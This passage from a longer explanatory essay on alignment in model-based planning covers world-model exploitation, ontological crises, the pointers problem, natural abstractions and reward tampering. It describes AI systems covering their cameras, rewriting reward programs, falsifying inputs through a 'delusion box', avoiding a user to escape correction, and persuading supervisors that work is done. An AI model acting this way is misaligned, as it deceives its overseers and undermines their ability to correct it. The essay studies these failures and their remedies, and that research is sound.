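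The formula is exact for the worst case and pessimistic for most others. In two exploitable examples with an effective horizon of ten, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's bound was almost 9 in each. A more serious problem is that *δ* depends on the single worst transition, whereas engineers usually measure a model's average error. If a model assigns a probability near 1 to one nearly impossible transition and predicts everything else perfectly, *δ* is close to 1 and, with *ε* at 1, the safe horizon is about two steps.

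### More search through the same model

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that moved from useful search to exploiting errors in its world model. To get a simulated robot across a maze, the planner repeatedly adjusted a planned sequence of actions to reduce the predicted distance to a target. The researchers carried out the planned actions in the simulator at several stages. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten adjustments and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

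The same world model was still useful for comparing some plans. When Liu and colleagues used it to score eight recorded action sequences, the best one scored highest 27 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. For eight plans produced by the long search, its scores were no better than guessing at identifying the best one. To address this, they used a separate network, trained on recorded behaviour, to propose plans aimed at the goal. Taking the best-scoring of 100 proposals, with no further adjustment, gave a real error of 20.2, lower than the search achieved at any stage.

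Harder search does not always have this effect. A planner may fail because it never tries a good plan, in which case more search should help, or because the model overrates a bad one. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguished these cases by applying the planner's scoring rule to a plan known to work. On PushT, where a robot pushes a block into position, the rule usually rated the working plan above everything the planner had tried, so the search had missed it. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the rule did not rate the working plan higher in any of one model's 67 failures.

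The rule itself was sound on Metaworld. It separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when applied to what really happened, but 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions of the same events (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A search four times as large found plans with better predicted results in 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43 with one world model and rose from 27 to 34 with another. Both changes are small enough to be chance. On PushT, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model and from 68 to 70 with the second.

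Jia and colleagues then kept PushT and the planner fixed and degraded only the model by storing its parameters less precisely. For the first model, the share of failures in which the planner chose an overrated plan rose from 22 per cent to 80 per cent at six bits per parameter, and to 100 per cent at three. This is good evidence that the model's errors, rather than some feature of the task, determine whether the planner's search exploits them.

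### Overestimated values

An accurate world model is not always enough for good planning. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a planner's learned model with the true dynamics and found that the planner barely improved, because it still failed to find good plans. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent has ten actions at each step, and only one keeps it on the path to a reward. If it tries 1,000 random sequences in a perfect model, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding the right three-step sequence, but only about one chance in ten million of finding the right ten-step sequence.

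For this reason, and because prediction errors build up, many planners look only about three steps ahead and add a learned estimate of the total reward after that. The search can also exploit this estimate, which comes from a value function. Chang and colleagues compared two similar learning programs, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, whose world models were about equally accurate. Search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the tasks in one standard collection. When they added the same search to MR.Q, which normally acts without it, performance fell on 16 of the 17 tasks they used to compare the two programs.

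They trace the damage to the value function. During training, search chooses the actions, but the value function is trained to evaluate a faster policy that does not search. It must therefore estimate the value of actions that seldom appear in its data, and those estimates tend to be too high. Adding search to MR.Q greatly increased this overestimation, which was smallest on the only one of the 17 tasks where search helped.

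The remedy was to train ten value functions and use the lowest of their estimates, both in training and in the search. If the ten estimates for a familiar action range from 48 to 52, taking the lowest changes its value little, but if the estimates for an unfamiliar action range from 20 to 90, taking the lowest makes the search much less likely to choose it. The table gives average scores, on a different scale in each row.

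| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | With search added | With search and the lowest of ten estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The final version also includes some smaller changes, but taking the minimum clearly matters, since the Gym score dropped by 0.63 with two value functions instead of ten. On DeepMind Control, search with the remedy still did slightly worse than no search. The ten networks are trained on the same data and can share an error, so even the lowest of their estimates can be too high.

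Some failures come from how a planner uses its predictions. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again. These planners scored each plan by the predicted state at its end, which the robot never reached because it had replanned by then. Scoring the last step the robot would carry out fixed the failures on two of the standard tasks. The change was not enough on a deceptive navigation task, where the best planner with a single numerical score succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 to 92.7 per cent for planners that used waypoints and a local controller. What the world model had learned was usable, although an engineer who saw only the low success rate might have blamed the model.

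### Misalignment or mistake

The robot that leaves a carpet dirty because it misjudged its brush seems to have made a mistake. It was trying to remove dirt, and it would choose another plan if its designers corrected the model. The robot that covers its camera would keep its plan, because its prediction was already right. Asking whether a corrected model would change the plan is a reasonable way to tell the two apart, but it requires access to the system's predictions. Behaviour in a single case may not distinguish them, since every case of exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking with the same two policies.

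The test is less conclusive when the search takes place in training. Ha and Schmidhuber wanted a controller that would survive in the real game, but they selected one by its survival in the simulation. On this view, the simulation was part of the specified objective, and the controller that extinguished fireballs did very well on the wrong objective. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, distinguish systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment, and this controller did both.

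Correcting an inaccurate world model may not correct the behaviour of a system trained with it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a policy trained on experience generated by a world model can keep the biases it learned there even if it no longer uses the model. It seems right to call the resulting behaviour misalignment if it is competent and persists after the false prediction behind it has been corrected, and to call it a mistake if the system would drop the plan on learning what it leads to.

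A planner that checks its results can recover from many mistakes, though not from actions that cannot be undone. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that replanning after every few actions raised success in every case tested. In one maze, a planner that replanned with a small search reached its goal 89.6 per cent of the time, while one that searched far more widely but planned only once did so 77.1 per cent of the time.

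### Whether better data solve the problem

An obvious reply is that all this is temporary, because a model trained on more data makes smaller errors. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what the reply leaves out. Suppose engineers collect data, fit a model and compute a policy π̂ from it. Compared with any other policy π′, the extra cost of using π̂ is at most

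(planning error) + ½ [ *c*(π̂) + *c*(π′) ] × *K* × *e*.

Here *e* is the model's average error on the training data, *K* depends on the horizon and the range of costs, and the planning error is how much worse π̂ does than π′ in the model. The term *c*(π) measures how badly the data cover a policy π. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the data include that pair.

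If the costs range from 0 to 1 and *γ* is 0.9, *K* is 90. With an average error of 0.001 and perfect coverage, so that both ratios are 1, the model's errors add at most 0.09 to the cost. If the planner's policy instead spends a tenth of its time in a situation that makes up one part in 100,000 of the data, the ratio for that policy is 10,000 and the bound rises to about 450. The total cost cannot exceed 10, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

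Ross and Bagnell expect poor coverage to be common in practice. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate the cost, and a planner that minimises cost will then choose plans that lead there. More data from the same source need not help, because they reduce the average error only as far as the type of model allows, and the ratio multiplies the error that remains. If the source provides no data from a region, collecting more from it will not correct the model there.

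Data from the planner's own behaviour does help. Ross and Bagnell's method runs the current policy, adds the results to the data, refits the model and plans again. Half of the data always comes from a separate source of exploration. With this method, the ratio *c*(π̂) disappears from the bound. In tests with a simulated helicopter, it learned to hover with each of three sources of exploration, while training on a fixed dataset worked well with only one. The guarantee still requires that some available model fits all the data and that the exploration covers the states that good policies visit.

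More recent work applies the same idea to planners that use neural networks. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the model on states that the planner reaches, using a simulator to supply the correct outcomes. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new experience reduced but did not eliminate exploitation of the model's errors.

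The robot with 1,000 plans shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. If engineers picked 500 of the plans at random and tried each once, they would have a 50 per cent chance of never testing the carpet plan. A planner tests it first, and the result corrects the model. But if the model also overrated nine other plans, ranking them above the one that is actually best, the planner would try all ten and fail in the real world each time before it settled on a good plan. Such trials are acceptable when failure means only a dirty carpet, or when they can be run in an accurate simulator instead, but the method is poorly suited to plans that could cause a blackout.

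## Goals stated in the terms of a world model

Retraining a planner on new experience can improve its world model and break its goal at the same time. A planner scores the outcomes its model predicts, so its scoring rule has to refer to things the model contains. If the cleaning robot's model divides the office into floor tiles, each clean or dirty, its designers can score the number of clean tiles. If retraining later produces a finer model of carpet fibres, dust particles and films of grease, the rule has no tiles to count.

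An ontology is the set of objects, states and variables that a model uses to describe the world. Designers can write a scoring rule by hand only for an ontology they understand, which usually means one they designed themselves. A capable agent is likely to outgrow that ontology, and then someone or something has to translate the rule into the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis.

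### A corridor with one more cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it steps into an end wall. Its sensor reports only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so its utility function is 1 in the fourth cell and 0 in the others. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Most people would say it should still go to the right end, but its utility function is defined only for the four states in its old model.

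The solution is a mapping *φ* that turns each new state into a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states *t* that it might correspond to:

*U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *φ*(*t* | *s*) *U*<sub>old</sub>(*t*).

De Blanc finds *φ* by looking for the translation that best lets each model simulate the other. This requires a second mapping, *ψ*, from old states to new ones. If we translate a new state with *φ*, use the old model to predict what a step to the left will do, and translate the result back with *ψ*, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when we start from an old state, and a state and its translation should give the same sensor readings.

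Let *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ be the old and new models' transition probabilities for action *x*, let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be their probabilities for each sensor reading, and let *D* be the KL divergence, added up over states. The two mappings should make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ [ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *ψT*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*ψ*) ] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*ψ*).

De Blanc's program started from random mappings and kept making changes that lowered the total. This method, hill-climbing, can get stuck at a mediocre answer, so he took the best of ten runs. The table shows the result, and its last column shows the same mapping applied to a different goal.

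| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal goes to the right end, as it should. But this case is easy, mainly because the agent can sense when it has arrived. Each model has exactly one cell where the sensor detects the right end, so the sensor readings are almost enough to determine which cells match.

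Suppose the designers had instead wanted the agent in the third of the four cells. The mapping would send that cell to the fourth of the five, which is correct if they meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end". Neither model includes which one they meant, and de Blanc's criterion favours mappings that make the models' predictions agree, regardless of why the designers chose that cell.

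The corridor is also tiny, and both ontologies describe it as a row of cells. Each mapping has 20 entries, whereas a mapping between two models with a million states each would have a trillion. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

His other example is much harder. An agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The designers still want the same temperature and would notice if the region were cold, but no state of the new model has a label like "the right end". If the agent completely failed to translate the goal into the new model, it would probably behave strangely enough to alarm somebody. A translation that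 lost only one small part of the goal would be harder to notice.

### Avoiding the translation

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over percepts, the inputs the agent receives, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, always tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. In the corridor, the goal of getting the "right end" reading as often as possible would not need translating if the agent discovered a fifth cell.

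De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the environment, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. The cleaning robot that covers its lens has this kind of goal. Its score would stay well defined under any change of ontology, but covering the lens would still leave the floor dirty.

Another reply is that the crisis comes from an avoidable design choice. De Blanc assumes that the agent discards one ontology and adopts another. An agent whose beliefs and utility function share a single ontology would never do this, so its utility function would still apply after a new discovery. If the ontology were flexible enough, the agent would describe the discovery in the old terms. If not, it would become more and more confused.

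Even so, the old terms may stop meaning what the designers intended. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* illustrates this with programmers who want to find diamonds in an AI system's world model. They write a quantum chemistry simulation and fix it as the model's laws of motion. A search then chooses only the starting state and the rule that connects simulated states to observations. The programmers expect real diamonds to appear in the simulation as simulated diamonds, which they could count.

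But a simulation that rich can contain a working computer. The search may settle on a starting state in which the simulated atoms form a computer that runs some other, more efficient model of the world. The predictions would be excellent, but the real diamonds would correspond to data in the simulated computer's memory. A goal that counted simulated diamonds would then return a number unrelated to the number of real diamonds.

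The post accepts that a tight enough restriction can work. Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture because their structure doesn't let them do anything else. It is hard to see what similar restriction would work for "diamond".

### The pointers problem

The designers in these examples at least wrote the original ontology. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers goals whose original ontology is in people's heads.

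1. People infer most of the things they care about. Trees, cars and a friend's happiness are hidden variables in a person's model of the world, which the person uses to explain what they see and hear.
2. People's values depend on these hidden variables. Somebody who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a smiling face, which could be a grimace.
3. The true values of the variables matter, and the person may never learn them. You can hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living well, and never find out.
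4. An AI system has its own model with its own variables. Some of the person's variables may match nothing in that model, or nothing in the world.
5. If the system uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes. If it uses its own, the person's values may not be defined.

The pointers problem is to say which variables in a person's model correspond to something outside it, what they correspond to, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth's extreme case is somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts to *be* happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts, so it is unclear what a helpful system should do. Trees, at the other extreme, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Examining one tells you something about the next, so even an alien with a very different model could work out what the word refers to.

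How much the answer matters varies by case. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will normally go on protecting their family, because few of their other values depended on ghosts. The answer matters more for happiness, because much of what people want depends on happiness.

Letting people judge possible worlds may not solve this problem, because they can judge only what they are shown. A system could show someone pictures from various possible worlds and learn from how the person ranks those worlds. Wentworth supposes that one of them contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention. If the pictures don't show the genocide, the person ranks that world as highly as an otherwise identical one without it. If the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the system may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

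A rating depends on what the person can infer from the pictures, so any two worlds that produce the same pictures get the same rating. The ratings therefore fit equally well whether the person cares about victims or about photographs of victims, and more ratings of the same kind would not help tell which is true.

The person could rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures, but would need an accurate model of the world and enough time and brainpower to foresee what each action leads to. The actions would also have to make sense in that model. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have made sense to anyone in a premodern society. Watching what people choose is no better, because we can't tell from their choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

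In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski doubts that people should want a general method for matching up two models. Suppose a system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese. Even with a perfect copy of your utility function, it could make plans that you would have good reason to reject. Demski therefore wants the system to learn people's values together with the standards of belief that they would endorse on reflection. By those standards, the system should use its own model if people have good reason to trust it. People also have long experience of discovering that something they valued does not exist, and the system could learn how they think one should respond.

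This approach handles the case of ghosts better than any fixed translation would. But it requires the system to learn what people would endorse on reflection, which is at least as hard to observe as a friend's happiness, and designers would probably have to teach it through the same kinds of ratings and choices.

### Natural abstractions

The pointers problem would be much less serious if AI systems tended to form the same concepts as people. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that some low-dimensional summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many kinds of minds should converge on them, according to *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against it.

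The standard example is a gas in a box, which Wentworth describes in *The Plan* (2025). Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. Soon, no observer can predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, so both have reason to use something like temperature.

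Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such a match is certain. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about *X*₂ from seeing *X*₁. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if its value can also be worked out from either part alone. Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two distant regions of the gas.

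If Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. Alice's variable can be worked out from either part, so it contains only information that the two parts share. All the shared information goes through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. No weaker condition guarantees this, because Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his variable, and each would then have to determine Alice's.

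The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where a complete toss-up would be 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the same question.

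A colleague's happiness doesn't fit the conditions nearly as well. Suppose the two parts are the colleague's behaviour on Monday and on Tuesday. One day's behaviour often leaves it unclear whether somebody is happy. Happiness also doesn't account for everything the two days have in common, such as a head cold or an approaching deadline. Comparing longer periods would help with the first difficulty but not the second. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a system's model contains anything from which happiness could be calculated, though it may. Wentworth and Lorell note that even where a translation exists, the agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to what.

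Wentworth considers natural latents a starting point and lists much that is still missing, including an account of how a trained network represents such variables. A commenter on *The Plan* accepts that natural abstractions exist but thinks concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, and would be less natural for an AI system.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker claim, modelled on evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both had to swim fast and both have backbones. Squid hunt in the same sea but look nothing like them. Similarly, two learners may share a concept because they had similar data and pressures, and stop sharing it when either changes. *An Ontology of Representations* suggests that this is already true of AI systems, whose data describe the world at human scale, through human instruments and theories.

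### Evidence on shared representations

Experiments can test whether networks converge, but testing why is harder. In 2024 four researchers at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models approach a single shared representation of the world behind their data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes their main experiment, in which they gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models, then checked whether items close together in a vision model were also close together in a language model. The similarity rose steadily as the models became more powerful. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four, thinks the hypothesis is wrong. He points out that Wikipedia pictures and their captions are designed to contain much the same information, but that a catalogue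 can't replace a visit to an art museum.

Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common similarity measures give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and that the scores rise with the networks' width. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs of layers to compare and the highest of many scores is usually too high.

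Gröger and his co-authors corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeating the whole procedure to see what chance alone would produce. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained. This measure is hard to inflate, because with 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks agree on only about one per cent of neighbours.

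You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed up two questions: which items are related, and how strongly. The nearest-neighbour measure tests the first, while the measures of overall arrangement depend on the second. They therefore built a measure of overall arrangement that tests which items are related. For each network, it finds the set of links that connects all the items with the least total distance, then counts how many links two networks share. After the same correction, larger models still agreed more on these links. The agreement weakened when the distances also had to match, and under strict matching the advantage of larger models faded.

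A planner may need to know how far apart concepts are, as well as which ones are linked. Suppose a person and a system both place "contented" next to "happy", and "sedated" somewhere beyond it. The person thinks sedation is a very poor substitute for happiness. If the system has the same links but puts all three close together, it may rate sedation almost as highly as happiness and find it much easier to bring about.

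Shared representations may also matter little for what models do. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale where 1 means identical, the models' similarity averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 after the point where a probe could begin to predict whether the answer would be right. The first figure should be given little weight because it comes from a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. By the same measure, untrained networks were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The fall in the later layers is harder to dismiss. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic point that two networks with similar internal structures need not represent the same thing, or anything real.

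Comparisons of language models with people give mixed results. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how five language models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. GPT-4 and three other models came closer to the human pattern than the older GPT-3.5 did, but model size explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in similarity. The models separated animacy from the other aspects more than people did, whereas the aspect people separated most was space. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a Llama model's internal representations to predict which of three things people would pick as the odd one out, and found that the representations diverged from human judgement on visual qualities.

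Together, these studies make it likely that a capable model has some counterpart to most everyday human concepts. They provide less evidence about whether that counterpart would work as a goal, because they compare how models and people treat ordinary words, pictures and problems, and a planner may search far beyond those.

### Reading a goal off the model

If a system's world model contains the right concept, designers could look for it there and build the objective from it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that this would be enough for alignment even if the rest of the system stayed opaque. Designers would find the variable for, say, human happiness, and write a score that depends directly on it instead of on camera images or ratings. They could then retrain the system on that score, or keep only the world model and train a new policy to go with it. This would solve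 the pointers problem in practice, because people would inspect the model and translate the goal into its variables themselves.

The proposal relies on natural abstractions to make the concepts recognisable. It also assumes that a capable system will store its knowledge in a consistent format, because many parts of the system need to use it. The post itself reports evidence against this assumption. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. The post predicts that more capable systems will keep their facts in one place, which is plausible for a system that plans across many domains but has not yet been confirmed.

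Even if the concept were found, using it to score plans would make it an evaluator, and the planner would search for whatever rates highest on it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes what can happen under that kind of pressure. Ordinary image classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but adding optimised changes that people see as faint noise can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. The classifier's concept of an apple matches the human one on natural photographs, but optimisation can find images where the two differ.

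The same post describes a partial remedy. Researchers trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required the answers to match. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people. For instance, the change optimised to turn a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. Training had brought the network's concepts closer to human ones by building in a specific feature of human vision, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for happiness.

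## Systems that model how they are judged

A search can find an image that fools a classifier without representing the classifier. A planner with a detailed world model may also represent whatever judges it, because the judge is part of the world. For example, a camera takes a picture, a program turns the picture into a number, and a cable carries the number to the system as a reward. People write the program and may also give ratings or press a button. Once the model predicts how these parts behave, a plan can include changing them.

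Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a system that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. A person who sees the apricot there presses a button, which sends the system a reward. The designers intend the system to earn the reward only by putting the apricot on the plate, but a system that understands the arrangement could instead trick the person, press the button itself, change what its sensors report about the button, or take over the channel that carries the reward.

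*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term "reward tampering" for cases in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. A robot that polishes one tile all night because its designers' formula overvalues that tile is reward hacking without tampering. Tampering may not require special access. In some versions of Super Mario, a bug lets players run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves, so a capable game-playing system could rewrite its score from inside the game.

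### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a small program *d* to the box. When the world produces an observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first *d* changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any program, including one that ignores the world.

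Their agents are idealised planners modelled on AIXI. The first kind maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations, so it can have the box report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it would earn without using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

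*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work switches when it is about 67 per cent sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 switches at about 91 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration will make the agent sure enough to switch.

A second kind of agent is designed to make its observations show, as soon as possible, that it has reached some goal, so it uses the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A third kind is designed to predict its observations correctly, so it has the box produce something easy to predict. The fourth kind is designed to learn as much as possible about its environment. Only this agent has a reason not to rely on the box, because it learns nothing from output that it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments rather than complete proofs.

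One suggestion is that knowledge-seeking agents may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This avoids self-deception by giving up the designers' goal. An office-cleaning robot that sought only knowledge would have no particular reason to clean the floors, and might dismantle the office to study it.

A deluded agent may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can alter the agent's code. A reward-maximising agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. In a simplified case, its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. It can falsify its reward without changing its other observations, so it can still see threats coming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, which prevents them from seeing danger.

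### Scoring the world model instead of the signal

People can usually tell that a pleasant illusion is an illusion, and they often care about things they cannot see. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight and, he believes, resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and he judges whether they are by consulting his mental model of them. He proposes that AI systems do the same. The agent first learns a model *q* of its environment from its history *h* of actions and observations. It then computes its utility from the states *z* that the model says the world may be in:

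*u*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*<sub>*q*</sub>(*h*, *z*).

In one of his two examples, the environment contains a switch that is on or off. The switch keeps its position for four steps and is then set at random. The agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the switch's position. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average of 0.875. It can also override its own sensor and see whatever it likes, but this doesn't affect the switch. It would then have to guess on every step and would average 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

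In his other example, the agent has to infer a variable it never observes from two that it does. Again the agent does better by keeping its sensors accurate, since false readings would make its estimates worse.

Hibbard says that two examples do not prove a whole class of agents safe. In both, the agent needs new information because the environment keeps changing at random. If the environment were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. The designers also have to describe what they want before the agent has learned its model, and the description must later match something in that model. Hibbard assumes an algorithm can do the matching, which leaves out most of the difficulty of translating a goal into a new ontology.

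The approach also depends on the model being right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-deception, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. This is a fair reply, but it does not cover model exploitation, where the search selects a plan because of the model's mistake.

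### Changing the reward function or its input

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering that need different remedies. In *reward function tampering*, the system changes the rule that turns information into reward, for instance by editing its source code. In *input tampering*, it leaves the rule alone and changes the information the rule receives. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination.

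The cleaning robot can do either. Suppose it could spend one minute rewriting its reward program to give 1,000 points a minute, whatever the camera shows. The table compares this with its earlier options of sweeping for 20 minutes or covering the lens. Each column shows a different way of scoring the three plans for the next hour.

| Plan | Reward the robot will receive | Present rule applied to predicted images | Present rule applied to predicted floor |
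|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, then rest | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Rewrite the reward program | 59,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the lens | 59 | 59 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the reward it will receive rewrites the program that computes its reward. The remedy is to score every future with the reward function that the robot has when it plans. If Θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the settings of the reward function at time *t*, the robot planning at time *k* maximises the sum of *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; Θ<sub>*k*</sub>) over future states *S*<sub>*t*</sub>, instead of the sum of *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; Θ<sub>*t*</sub>). A plan to rewrite the program and leave the floor dirty then earns no reward under the current function, however much the new program would give it.

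This does not stop the robot from covering the lens. Covering it leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it a blank image, which the current function counts as clean. Removing this incentive requires the approach in the third column, where the function scores what the robot believes about the floor. Hibbard proposed this approach, and Everitt and colleagues show how to combine it with the first remedy.

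*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* gives a related reason why a planner might refuse to stimulate its own reward signal. If training were still running, the resulting high reward would keep changing the system's parameters until it no longer pursued anything it values now. A planner that judged this future by its present values would consider it a disaster.

A system that plans using its present reward function can avoid correction when that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the function, and stepping on two other squares lets the system change the rewards itself. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A system that uses its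 present function, and predicts that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

A third version plans as if its present reward function will also choose all its later actions. This gives it no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a system has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function affects the world only through the system's own actions, and if it scores states of the world without regard to which reward function is in force. The first condition could fail if other people can read the function, because the system might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

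A reward function that scores a system's beliefs has to interpret them correctly, and retraining can change how the system stores them. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. A system that predicted this could have a reason to prevent improvements to its own world model. Planning as if the present model will stay in use removes that reason, but the system may still find beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

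### When people are part of the reward process

Designers often train a reward function on human feedback rather than write it by hand, and they may keep training it while the system is in use so that they can correct mistakes as they appear. But *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that a system that learns its reward function while maximising reward has a reason to influence the person giving the feedback. A cleaning robot, for example, could earn reward faster by persuading its supervisor that the floor looks fine than by sweeping it.

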